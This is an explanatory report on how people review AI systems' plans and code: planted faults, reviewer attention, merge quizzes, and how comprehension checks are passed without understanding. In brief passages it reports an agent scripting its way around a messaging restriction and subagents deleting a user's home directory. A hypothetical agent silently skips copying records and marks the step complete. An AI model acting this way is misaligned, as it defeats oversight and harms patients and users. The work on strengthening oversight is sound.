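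Every solution first had to pass the researchers' automatic tests. An experimenter then planted four faults in each of the two solutions a participant had produced. For the third task, the experimenter gave participants a ready-made solution containing five faults. Participants had to mark the faults without running the code or using other aids.

| | Self-written code | Code produced with AI | Unseen code |
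|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Average time spent on the code | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Modelled time per fault found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

The modelled times come from a statistical analysis that adjusts for the task, the order and the participants' skills. All three differences in time were statistically significant, though the difference between self-written and AI-produced code was only narrowly so (*p* = 0.043). Working with the chatbot cut programming time from almost 25 minutes to about 14 and a half. People later spent an extra half minute looking for faults in the code, but they still missed more of them.

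Someone reviewing an AI system's plan is usually in the same position as the people reading code they hadn't seen before. Those readers missed a third of the faults, even though they knew there were some and had only one short piece of code to search. A reviewer of a 40-step plan has much more to read and normally expects the plan to be sound.

The better results for the other two kinds of code partly reflect memory. Participants had seen that code before anyone planted faults in it, and they said they had found 59.3% of the faults in self-written code, and 34.3% of those in AI-produced code, by remembering the original. A reviewer reading a plan for the first time has no correct version to remember. The hospital should not plant a fault in a plan the reviewer has already read, because this would test whether they notice a change.

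In an unplanned analysis, Oertel and colleagues found that people were slower to find faults if more of their final code came from the chatbot, or if they had copied more of the task description into their prompts. This suggests that people who think about the task themselves understand the result better, but it may also be that less able people relied more on the chatbot.

The tasks were tiny and the AI model, Qwen3-32B, was modest. The researchers ran it on their own computer with its reasoning mode switched off. In their trials, it failed the grading task on all ten first attempts when given only the description. A stronger model might leave people with less to correct and so less reason to understand the code. Or it might produce code closer to what they expect, which would be easier to check. The experiment cannot show which effect would be larger.

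### False threats at airports

Airport baggage screeners have to find planted threats throughout their careers. Threat image projection software inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener gets feedback on whether they spotted it. Many countries require it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that, under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum catch rate must take remedial training and pass a test before resuming screening.

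At the European airport in their study, screeners caught 88% of the projected threats, but some may have been too easy to spot. The researchers asked 51 screeners to rate a sample of 600 such images. After correcting for how they chose the sample, they found that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed a threat where no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65% among images of loose items in a tray, compared with 8% for bags.

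Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners could start looking for signs of editing instead of weapons. Reviewers could likewise look for signs of editing instead of faults if an engineer's planted sentence differs in style from the AI system's prose. The hospital can reduce this risk by moving existing steps instead of writing new ones, and by making a few harmless edits to other plans. Faults that occurred in earlier plans are also likely to be more realistic than invented ones.

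An organisation that plants its own faults may also make them too easy because it wants good results. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) sends role players through its checkpoints to test its staff. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, reported that an independent contractor's tests indicated that the TSA's own results had probably overstated its staff's performance. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 88% caught in Europe, because the tests and staff were different, but it is a good reason to have outsiders plant some of the faults. Complete records also help, and GAO recommended keeping them for the TSA's projected images.

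The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), only suggests a similar exercise. *Human review*, its guidance on people who check AI decisions, mentions "mystery shopping" in which "deliberately misleading information is provided if the human disagrees with the AI". It lists this as an option to consider, not among the ways to meet the regulator's expectations, which include logging when reviewers override the AI and giving them a manageable caseload. Taken literally, the wording means reviewers get the misleading information after they object, which would test whether someone can persuade them to drop the objection. ICO doesn't explain how to choose the misleading information or score the results.

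### Why people miss rare faults

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched for tools in cluttered images. When the share of images containing a tool fell from 50% to 1%, the share of tools that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. People also miss rare types of target more often than common ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a phone game in which players searched bags for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

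People who rarely encounter a target seem to become less willing to report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for answering "present" rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell whether a target was there didn't reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average. The shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, probably because most of that feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find.

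These were searches of images, and reading a plan is a slower, different task. But if AI systems' plans are usually sound, reviewers will also get used to finding nothing. Planting faults makes faults more common, so it may improve reviewing as well as measure it.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this on letter searches. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among L-like shapes in 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays that each contained a T and showed students afterwards where it was, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with no rise in false alarms.

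In the second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. The more often the added displays contained one of the letters, the more students improved at finding it. When all the added displays contained the same letter, students got no better at finding the other one. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter the researchers had planted most often, which may explain these results. They did not look at more shapes.

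If every fault the hospital plants is a step out of order, its reviewers may therefore become good at checking the order of steps but no better at noticing a missing backup. The hospital should plant many kinds of fault, but it can't plant a kind that nobody there has thought of, and the experiment gives no reason to expect reviewers to get better at catching those.

The benefit also requires many planted faults. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, students saw twice as many planted Ts as ordinary ones. A second reviewer may be a better use of the time, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases in simulated breast screening did not improve sensitivity over screening each case twice.

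### Do reviewers who understand more stop more bad plans?

Comprehension checks are worth the effort only if reviewers who understand plans better also stop more of the bad ones. This seems likely, but there is little evidence for it.

In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people who rated their understanding of their code one point higher on a 5-point scale needed 19.6% less time per fault. This links self-rated understanding to speed, but it doesn't show whether reviewers who score higher on a test stop more bad plans. Research on the illusion of explanatory depth found that self-ratings are often wrong, and 60 of the 66 ratings in this experiment were a 4 or a 5. Oertel and colleagues also doubt whether finding faults measures comprehension, because remembering the original code helped people so much.

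Balepur and colleagues linked a real test score to later work, but that work was adding features to a website, not rejecting bad proposals. By contrast, in the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, seeing a model's formula could help people predict its estimates but made them worse at correcting a large error. None of these studies tested how well people understood a plan and then counted how many bad plans they stopped.

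An organisation can plant faults in plans to test whether reviewers who score well on comprehension questions catch more of them. Reviewers answer questions about the unaltered parts of a plan, then decide whether to approve it. Suppose they catch 160 of 200 faults after scoring well and 120 of 200 after scoring badly. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 29. With only 20 reviews in each group, the same catch rates would give an interval from −8 to 48 points, which is compatible with no link between comprehension scores and catching faults.

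Even if reviewers who score better on questions about a plan catch clearly more of its planted faults, understanding may not be the reason. Careful people may do better at both tasks, and an easy plan may raise both results. The organisation should therefore compare how often the same reviewer catches faults in plans they understood well and in plans of similar difficulty that they understood badly. If the two rates are about the same, choosing careful reviewers may achieve as much as questioning reviewers about every plan.

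### Keeping planted faults out of use

A planted fault becomes dangerous if the reviewer misses it and nobody removes it. This can't happen at airports, because the weapon exists only on the screen. In plan review, staff or an AI system might carry out the text the reviewer approved. Suppose a group of hospitals plants 500 faults a year and staff forget to withdraw one altered plan in 1,000, whether or not the reviewer caught the fault. The chance that at least one altered plan stays in circulation within a year is then about 39%.

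Withdrawing the altered copy should therefore not depend on someone remembering to do it. The hospital can keep altered copies in a system with no connection to the databases, and have the software that carries out plans refuse any text that differs from the original. The reviewer's approval of the altered copy should never count as approval of anything else. If a plan is too urgent for a second reading, the hospital shouldn't plant a fault in it.

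A planted fault can also cause trouble when the reviewer catches it. The reviewer may tell the wards that the migration is off, and the wards may send home the extra staff they had called in for the night. The engineer has to reveal that the fault was planted before anyone acts on the rejection.

The reviewer may also stop looking once they have found one fault. Stephen Mitroff, a psychologist who studies visual search, explains in Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help* that finding one target makes people quicker to see similar ones, but that a radiologist who has just found a tumour may miss a broken bone. A reviewer who has spotted the planted fault, the misplaced deletion, may overlook a real one, the missing allergy records between steps 18 and 23. When the reviewer turns to the original plan, they should reread all 40 steps, not just check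 that the engineer has put the deletion back at step 31.

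## What software code review shows

In code review, one programmer reads another's change to a piece of software before it takes effect. The programmer making the change edits a copy of the software, then opens a pull request, which shows the lines added and removed (the diff). A colleague reads the diff, comments on particular lines, asks for corrections and eventually approves the change, often by writing "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). The team then merges the change into the shared version.

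AI systems now write many of these changes, so code review is probably the largest real-world case of people approving proposals from machines. Bodkin and colleagues cite statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure that AI wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026. All three companies sell such systems, and the figures are self-reported.

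Approving a pull request is safer than approving most plans. The reviewer sees the finished work instead of a description of it, and the team can test the code before merging it and can usually undo a bad merge. The hospital's reviewer can't undo step 31, which deletes the old database. If code reviewers struggle despite these advantages, people who approve plans of similar size and difficulty probably will too.

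### Understanding was already the hard part

In 2013, long before AI was writing code changes, Bacchelli and Bird reported that reviewers named understanding the changes as their main difficulty. In 2014, McIntosh and colleagues found that software had fewer defects after release when people had participated more in reviewing it. Bodkin and colleagues cite both studies to support their view that reviewing code is mainly a matter of understanding it.

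The second finding is a correlation. Teams that discuss changes at length may also test them more thoroughly, which alone could reduce defects. Reviewers can also participate without understanding a change, for example by discussing the name of a variable without knowing what the change does.

### More code for the same reviewers

*Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that …* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. The survey, reported in November 2026, had 377 respondents in the US and Europe, 325 of whom completed it. Half said that developers opened at least 25% more pull requests than before they had AI tools, and 67% said that pull requests had grown. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, according to 45% of respondents.

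In the survey, 82% of respondents said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Another 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. A hospital reviewer who understood only the intent of the migration could easily miss the gap between steps 18 and 23.

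CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and so benefits from a finding that human reviewers can't keep up. But respondents rated their own understanding, and people tend to rate themselves too highly, so they could understand less than they think. The 26% figure is also based on a comparison, so a reviewer who understands neither kind of code well could truthfully say that they understand both equally.

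Reviewers could handle more code if they knew where to focus, but 68% of respondents said that reviewers do not consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system.

Lyu and colleagues heard similar complaints in 20 interviews with people who build coding agents, conducted between February and May 2026. One said a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, so people had started to give up on reading them. Another described a backlog of pull requests because colleagues were producing work quickly without reviewing it all. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore.

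### Counting comments in public AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues counted what reviewers did on GitHub, a website where teams store and review code, rather than relying on what people say about their own reviewing in interviews and surveys. They analysed 1,278 projects from 179 prominent AI developers and 857 AI-related projects from 45 larger organisations. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when their methods detected no AI use in any pull request, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter contained between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests.

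The researchers looked separately at 42 accounts that had merged 300 or more pull requests in a quarter, which they call fleet operators because such accounts use automation to submit changes in bulk. They divided the remaining pull requests by whether they could detect any use of AI. They measured attention by counting the comments people wrote on particular lines, per thousand lines changed, in pull requests that a person had reviewed.

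| Pull requests | Share that another person reviewed | Comments per thousand lines by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | About 80%, as in early 2024 | 46% of the early 2024 rate |
| AI use detected | Typically about 8 percentage points lower | 36% of the early 2024 rate |
| From fleet operators | Below 30% at the lowest, against about 50% in early 2024 | Much lower, with line comments on only 3–7% of pull requests |

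People therefore still reviewed most ordinary pull requests, but they left far fewer comments relative to the length of the requests. An organisation that tracked only whether reviews took place would have seen almost no change.

The difference in review rates between pull requests with and without AI is less certain. It disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight, which suggests that a few very active contributors caused it. Among projects that were active throughout, the fleet operators' review rate also fell less, to a median of 40%.

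The fall in comment rates may come largely from the growth in code. Over the same period, the amount of code that the median regular contributor submitted rose 183%, to 2.83 times its earlier level. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, the rate would have fallen to about 35% of what it was, close to the observed 36% and not far from 46%. This comparison is rough, because the growth figure describes a typical contributor and the comment rates cover all pull requests. But it suggests that reviewers may be working about as hard as before and spreading their attention over nearly three times as much code.

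Pull requests without detected AI showed a similar decline, but some of their code probably came from AI systems that left no trace. The researchers estimate that at least 17% of all pull requests involved AI by the end, based on the traces they found. The similar decline therefore does not show that AI is irrelevant.

Comments are only a proxy for understanding. One reviewer may study a change for an hour, understand it and have nothing to add, while another leaves five remarks about spelling. Comments could also become rarer because automatic tools now catch small mistakes, or because colleagues discuss changes by phone. Bodkin and colleagues accept that neither a falling nor a stable comment rate proves how well reviewers understand the work. They would use the rate to help choose which work to examine in the oral audits they propose. Public projects may also differ from the private work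 of the large AI companies, where they think other kinds of inspection may replace code review.

### Checking the agent's plan instead of its code

Some developers save time by reviewing a coding agent's plan and paying less attention to the code it then writes. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Many drafted a plan with the agent before it started. They rarely watched it work, and one developer said, "I don't care what it does in between." When the agent had finished, several treated the plan as a faithful account of what it had done and judged the quality of the result by that of the plan.

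Dhanorkar and colleagues identify this as one of four shortcuts. Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries for signs of trouble, and trusted the agent when they did not know the subject. The researchers regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can inspect. One developer instead read and approved every line, because colleagues in meetings relied on the developer to know exactly how the code worked.

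The sample is small, and 12 of the 17 interviewees worked for Microsoft, the researchers' employer, so the interviews show that the habit exists but not how common it is. Agents have also improved since 2025. They may now keep to their plans more reliably, but they take on longer tasks, which give them more chances to depart from the plan.

The developers had reason to doubt that agents follow plans. One who relied on detailed plans had seen an agent make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and choose differently. Another said that agents sometimes follow instructions and sometimes "go on a tangent". More recent cases come from the interviews by Lyu and colleagues. One agent spent nearly an hour writing scripts before it found a way around a restriction on broadcasting messages. Another started several thousand subagents, which lost track of their instructions and deleted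 a user's home directory.

Some developers argue that people need not read the code at all. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues would treat the code as a black box, provided that people took full responsibility for the specification and the tests. An interviewee of Lyu and colleagues compared this to compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. Programmers once checked the translation by hand, and most eventually stopped. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a compiler applies fixed rules to a precise language, while an agent interprets ordinary language and has to decide what the instructions leave open. Two runs on the same specification can therefore produce programs that behave differently in cases nobody tested.

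A comprehension check that covers only the plan can't show whether the agent will follow it. Suppose the hospital's reviewer passes every question about step 23. Overnight, the connection is slow, so the agent copies the allergy records only of patients currently on the wards, leaves the rest for later and marks the step as complete. The next morning, a returning patient is given penicillin without a warning because their allergy record hasn't been copied.

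To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a reviewer understands 90% of the plans they approve, and agents follow 80% of plans closely enough for that understanding to apply. If these are independent, the reviewer understands what will happen in 72% of cases. A comprehension check that ensured the reviewer understood every plan they approved would raise this only to 80%. Raising it further would require making agents keep to their plans or noticing when they don't.

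An examiner can cover part of the gap by asking what the plan leaves to the agent, for example what it may do if the copying at step 23 is slow. If the reviewer cannot tell from the plan, the plan needs a rule for that case. The hospital can then enforce the most important rules in software. In a survey by Lyu and colleagues of 80 people who build coding agents, 80.8% said it was effective to enforce high-risk limits through measures such as restricted permissions and explicit human authorisation, instead of relying on written instructions. For example, the agent's account could lack permission to delete the old database until a person has compared the two sets of records.

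The hospital should also compare the log of the agent's actions with the plan after each stage, and treat a material departure as a new plan that needs its own approval. It should record which AI model will carry out the plan. Lyu and colleagues report that an update by the model's provider can change how an agent behaves even when the team has changed nothing, so a reviewer who correctly predicted the agent's behaviour before an update may be wrong about the same plan afterwards.

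### Comprehension debt and cognitive debt

Developers who accept code they don't understand may have to work it out later, when something breaks. Jason Gorman, who trains software developers, called this future work comprehension debt, according to *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026). The term is modeled on technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts in the code create later. Engineers can find technical debt by inspecting the code, but comprehension debt is a lack of knowledge, so it can grow while the code is tidy and every test passes.

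*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines a closely related term, "cognitive debt", as the accumulated gap between what a person or team understands and what their present or future work requires them to understand. Under this definition, a developer does not need to understand everything, as long as someone on the team does and the others can find that person. Some writers use "comprehension debt" for an individual's gap and "cognitive debt" for the team's.

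Ahmad studied 621 diary entries by 207 students at a Swedish university during an eight-week software project. Some students pasted in AI-written code that worked, then found at a later stage that they didn't understand it well enough to change it. Ahmad argues that students who turn to AI because they lack knowledge are the least able to notice its mistakes, so telling them to check the output is not enough. One student avoided the problem by rewriting AI-generated code and making sure they understood it before using it.

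Beginners' diaries are weak evidence about professionals, but the professionals Lyu and colleagues interviewed described taking on the debt knowingly. "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code," one said, adding that there was no choice but to keep going. Lyu and colleagues found two main responses, neither of which requires anyone to understand the existing code. Some teams hand the faulty code back to an AI system and rerun the tests, which 53.9% of survey respondents rated as effective, the lowest figure for any of the 12 practices studied. The other response is to preserve the specifications and tests so that an AI system can regenerate the code when necessary, which 67.1% rated as effective.

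A team can sensibly put off understanding a prototype it will soon throw away. But calling this a debt assumes that someone can still understand the work later and fix any problems. If the hospital's reviewer understands the plan only after step 31, the old database is already gone. The reviewer therefore needs to understand the irreversible steps before they begin, even if other questions wait.

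### Quizzes that block a merge

A merge quiz is meant to prevent this debt by making a developer answer questions about a pull request before the team can merge it. Two such tools, Commit Comprehension Gate and PR Quiz, run as GitHub Actions, which are automatic procedures that GitHub starts when something happens in a project.

The maker of the first tool describes it in IslandBytes, in *I built a merge gate that quizzes developers on their own code*. It works as follows:

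1. A developer opens a pull request, and the tool sends the diff to Claude, Anthropic's AI model.
2. Claude writes three multiple-choice questions about the logic of the change.
3. The tool posts the questions as a comment on the pull request and blocks the merge.
4. The author of the pull request replies with the answers. The tool ignores answers from anyone else.
5. The tool compares the replies with the answer key and unblocks the merge if all three are right.

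The author can try as many times as they like. The questions stay the same unless the author adds new code, in which case Claude writes three more. The tool has no database, so it stores the answer key in a hidden part of the comment that contains the questions. The key is encoded as base64, a standard way of representing data as text, and anyone who opens the comment's source can decode it.

PR Quiz appeared in July 2025. Its maker, dkamm, describes it in *A GitHub Action that quizzes you on a pull request*. An OpenAI model writes the quiz from the code changes and comments, and the developer answers on a temporary web page. A team can choose the model, limit the number of attempts and exempt changes below a certain size. In limited testing, dkamm found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, wrote better questions but cost more.

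Commit Comprehension Gate tests the author of a pull request but not the colleague who approves it. This makes sense if the author had an agent write the code, because the author is then the first person to review it. But if the agent opens the pull request from its own account, no person is eligible to take the test.

A quiz on the diff also covers only part of what a reviewer needs to know. A commenter on PR Quiz pointed out that effective reviewers compare a change with their own idea of how to do the task, and doubted that a quiz could capture this. dkamm replied that the tool could generate better questions if it also had the rest of the code, the design documents and earlier discussions. In the hospital example, a quiz on step 18 alone would not cover the allergy records, because they first appear in step 23.

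Other commenters asked what happens when the model gets the answer wrong, which is a problem with any answer key that an AI system writes without supervision. For code, automated analysis is sometimes a better source of answers. One commenter described an earlier project in which novice programmers also answered questions about their own code, but a tool checked their answers by analysing the program. For example, a tool can find out what a function returns for a given input by running the function.

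No known trial has tested whether either quiz improves understanding or reduces defects. Shen and Tamkin's experiment used a quiz to measure what developers had learned, but did not require anyone to pass it before merging code. Tavantzis and colleagues say that researchers still need to evaluate the practices proposed to counter cognitive debt.

Software companies could run such a trial more easily than most organisations, because they merge so many changes. They could assign whole teams, rather than individual changes, to use a quiz or not, since developers who expect a quiz on some of their changes may study all of them more carefully. They could then compare the share of merged changes that each group later undid. If teams normally undo 5% of changes, a trial would need about 900 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 2.5%, and about 6,700 to detect a fall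 to 4%. It would need more in practice, because changes by the same team resemble one another. The researchers should also ask developers to explain a sample of changes a month later, because a quiz could reduce defects merely by making people look at the code again.

### What practitioners say about such gates

Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources on cognitive debt from February 2025 to September 2026, mostly articles by software practitioners. Several propose a comprehension gate, in which developers must show they understand AI-generated code before accepting or merging it. One proposal would require at least one person to understand each AI-generated change fully before it reaches users. Another would require the change's author to explain how it works normally, how it fails and why they chose this approach. A third would have developers configure the coding agent to quiz them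 and refuse to save the change until they can explain it.

These are proposals and personal experiences from people who chose to write about the subject, so they do not show how many teams use such gates or whether the gates work. Tavantzis and colleagues deliberately do not count how often each idea appears. They still recommend using code review as a gate. The reviewer should ask the author for the reasoning and assumptions behind a change. If the author cannot give them, the reviewer should treat this as a gap to close before merging, not as a reason to reject the work.

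Several practitioners would also limit the size of each change. One never generates more code than they can review in one sitting. If the hospital approves the migration in stages, it could similarly question the reviewer about steps 1 to 17 first and about the rest separately. It would still have to show the reviewer the whole plan, because a split between steps 18 and 23 would hide the missing allergy records.

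People disagree most about what to do with the scores. A commenter on PR Quiz would consider dismissing developers who often failed, and dkamm expected companies would love to track reviewers' results. Tavantzis and colleagues advise organisations to measure comprehension only for whole teams and keep it out of individual performance assessments. Developers who could lose their jobs for failing quizzes have a strong reason to hide what they don't understand.

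## How checks are passed without understanding

Reviewers who do not understand a plan can still pass a check on it, sometimes without cheating. Some guess well or pick up hints in the questions. Others get the answers from a colleague or an AI system, or study the plan only after they have approved it.

### Guessing

Suppose a check has three multiple-choice questions with four options each, and the reviewer must get all three right. Someone who guesses blindly passes 1 time in 64. If the wording lets them rule out one option in each question, they pass 1 time in 27, and if it rules out two, 1 time in 8. If someone with 1 in 8 odds gets three attempts, each with fresh questions, the chance of failing all three is (7/8)³, or about 67%, so they pass about 33% of the time. In the earlier example, 40 reviewers did not understand the plan. If they all guessed this way, about 13 would pass.

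Repeating the same questions helps a guesser even more. With two plausible options left in each of three questions, there are only eight combinations, so a reviewer who keeps track of which ones they have tried needs at most eight attempts. Merge quizzes that allow unlimited attempts at the same questions have this weakness.

Most reviewers also know something. One who is sure of two answers and guesses the third blindly passes 1 time in 4.

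Asking more questions makes it harder to pass by guessing, but the pass mark also matters. On a test of ten questions with two plausible options each, a guesser gets at least eight right about 5% of the time and all ten right about 0.1% of the time. But a reviewer who understands the plan and answers each question correctly 95% of the time would fail 40% of the time if the hospital required ten correct answers, and about 1% of the time if it required eight. Open questions nearly eliminate lucky guesses, but someone has to score the answers.

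### Clues in the questions

Test-wiseness is skill at scoring well on a test by using its form instead of knowledge of its subject. Thorndike introduced the idea in 1951, according to *The Relationships between Test-Wiseness*. The paper also quotes a 1965 definition by Millman, Bishop and Ebel, who described test-wiseness as the capacity to use the characteristics and format of a test, or the test-taking situation, to get a high score.

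A badly written question about the hospital plan shows how this works. Why is it risky to take orders between steps 18 and 23?

- The old orders are always lost.
- The old database never closes.
- The new system takes orders but can't yet check them for allergies, because the allergy records arrive only at step 23.
- The hospital has no computers.

Statements with "always" or "never" are seldom true, and the last option is absurd. The third option is the longest and most carefully worded, and it repeats words from the question. A reviewer could choose it without opening the plan.

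*Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students* (1985) describes a test whose questions deliberately contain such clues. A group of 39 new medical students averaged 64% and 66% on its two versions. Someone who got 65% of such questions right would pass the three-question check 27% of the time, or 62% of the time if allowed three attempts with fresh questions. These figures are probably close to an upper limit, because an ordinary quiz will not have a usable clue in every question.

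Crehan, Slakter and Koehler (1974), in *Longitudinal Studies of Test-Wiseness*, tested 539 pupils twice, two years apart, and found significant gains in test-wiseness in four of five comparisons. The pupils were growing up as well as gaining practice, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of coaching. But coaching would not have to teach much, because a reviewer who learned to rule out two options instead of one would pass more than three times as often. The study also found test-wiseness to be a stable characteristic, so the same reviewers would benefit in every check, and repeating the check would not even out their advantage.

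Question writers may not notice the clues they leave. *Test‐Wiseness for Teachers and Students* (Carter, 1986) reports that seventh-graders, when explaining how they had answered faulty questions, proved good at using secondary clues, while teachers seemed unaware that they provided any. Trying the questions on engineers who haven't read the plan, as suggested earlier, would expose many of the clues.

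### Memorised answers

A reviewer can also memorize the answers to repeated questions. Suppose the hospital asks in every migration which copy of the records staff can still use if they discover an error. After five migrations, a reviewer knows to say "the old database until the deletion, then the backup". That answer would be wrong for a plan that overwrites the old records while copying, but the reviewer would learn this only by reading the plan.

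Memorising is less of a problem where the job consists of knowing certain things by heart. The US Air Force planned a standard bank of up to 500 things that nuclear missile crews must know, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changes Take Root in Missile Community*. An officer who memorises the whole bank has learned what the Air Force wanted. But each AI plan is new, so no fixed bank can cover what its reviewer needs to know.

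### Shared answers: three scandals

The Air Force introduced that question bank after a cheating scandal at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Missile launch officers there took three tests a month, with about 30 questions each and a pass mark of 90%. At a Defense Department (2014) briefing, General Stephen Wilson said that four officers at the centre of a ring had shared test material by phone, including a photograph of a classified answer. The cheating may have begun in November 2011 and continued until November 2013. Investigators discovered it while searching officers' phones in a drug inquiry. The first announcement concerned 34 officers (Garamone, *34 ICBM launch officers implicated in cheating probe*). The number later grew to 100, including some who had only known about the cheating, and investigators cleared nine of them.

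Leaders sometimes chose whom to promote on test scores alone, so officers felt they had to score 100% rather than just pass. Wilson said none of them had needed the leaked answers to pass. A retest gives his claim some support. Of the 472 officers who took it, 95.6% passed, in line with earlier averages, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam*. But the retest covered the whole missile force, and most of its members had not been accused of cheating. Even if Wilson is right, the leak meant that the original scores could not show who knew the material.

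The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reports in *In the Matter of Ernst & Young LLP* (2022) that from 2017 to 2021, 49 audit staff at the accounting firm EY sent or received answer keys to ethics exams for accountants' licences, and hundreds of others cheated on continuing education courses. Many said they cheated because of their workload or because they had failed repeatedly. In June 2019, just after the SEC had asked EY about cheating, an employee told a manager that a colleague had emailed them exam answers. EY's reply to the SEC gave the impression that it had no current problem. The firm later admitted the facts and agreed to pay $100 million, according to the SEC's *Ernst & Young to Pay $100 Million Penalty* (2022).

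Between 2012 and 2015, more than 200 of EY's audit staff exploited a software flaw that let people pass tests with as little as one correct answer. The firm disciplined them and put prominent warnings on its tests, but added no controls to detect further cheating. After the head of its US business warned everyone again in June 2019, 91 people requested, used or shared answer keys.

In 2024, the US audit regulator fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million, the largest fine it had ever imposed (PCAOB, 2024). Hundreds of the firm's staff had shared answers to mandatory training tests between 2017 and 2022. *In the Matter of Marc Hogeboom* (2024) describes how they emailed documents and images or took the tests together. Hogeboom, the head of the audit practice, had subordinates sit with him while he took tests. The chairman of the firm's supervisory board left one test for a meeting, and a staff member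 finished it for him.

Staff at the Dutch firm got credit for courses only after passing the tests, which gave them a reason to cheat. The PCAOB blamed poor monitoring and the example set by leaders. The firm tracked only whether people had completed the tests, and it did almost nothing to investigate its staff until a whistleblower came forward in July 2022.

The cheating was not visible in the test results in any of the three cases. Organisations should therefore not treat a high pass rate as evidence that their reviewers are honest.

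Hundreds of people get the same questions in these tests, whereas a check on a plan may involve only one or two reviewers, so there are fewer people to share answers with. But if two reviewers approve the same plan, the first can tell the second what the examiner asked. Rank could also have the same effect as it did at KPMG. For example, a senior doctor who has to approve the migration might ask a junior engineer to sit in on the check.

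### Rehearsed explanations

A reviewer can also pass a check by memorizing an explanation that someone else wrote. The AI system that produced the plan can supply a good one within seconds. The reviewer can then correctly explain, for example, why step 12 stops entries before the copying begins, without understanding the explanation.

A follow-up question makes it harder to pass without understanding the plan. The examiner might ask what happens if a ward's computer loses its connection before step 12 and tries to send its stored orders at step 14. The old database no longer accepts entries and the new one isn't open yet, so staff will have to keep those orders on paper and enter them after step 18. A reviewer who understands the reason for step 12 can work this out.

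Rehearsing answers to follow-up questions soon becomes a lot of work. If an explanation has ten parts, each part has three likely follow-ups, and each answer to a follow-up invites three more, a reviewer has to prepare 10 + 30 + 90 = 130 answers. Learning how the plan works would probably take less effort. But follow-ups discourage rehearsal only if examiners are free to ask questions that aren't on their list, as Bodkin and colleagues want their auditors to be.

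### Help from an AI during the check

If reviewers answer online, they can paste the questions and the plan into a chatbot. Open-ended questions offer little protection, because a chatbot can write paragraphs as easily as it can answer multiple-choice questions. The check then measures the chatbot's performance instead of the reviewer's understanding. A chatbot that runs on the same AI model that wrote the questions is especially likely to match the answer key.

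Asking the questions face to face, with only the plan to refer to, removes most of this help. But the reviewer will probably have an AI assistant during the migration, so a check without one tests them under unfamiliar conditions and may fail people who would have coped. The hospital could let the reviewer use software to find and display parts of the plan, but not to analyse them. Most importantly, the reviewer needs to be able to notice when the assistant gives a wrong answer, which they can do only if they understand the plan without it.

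### Studying after the approval

Suppose a reviewer approves the hospital plan on Monday without reading it properly, learns on Tuesday that there will be a check, studies all night and passes on Wednesday. The reviewer now understands the plan and can withdraw the approval, which still protects patients if the migration is on Saturday, but not if it took place on Monday night.

In either case, passing the check gives a false picture of how the reviewer approves plans. If the hospital checks one approval in ten, the reviewer never spends a night studying the other nine plans.

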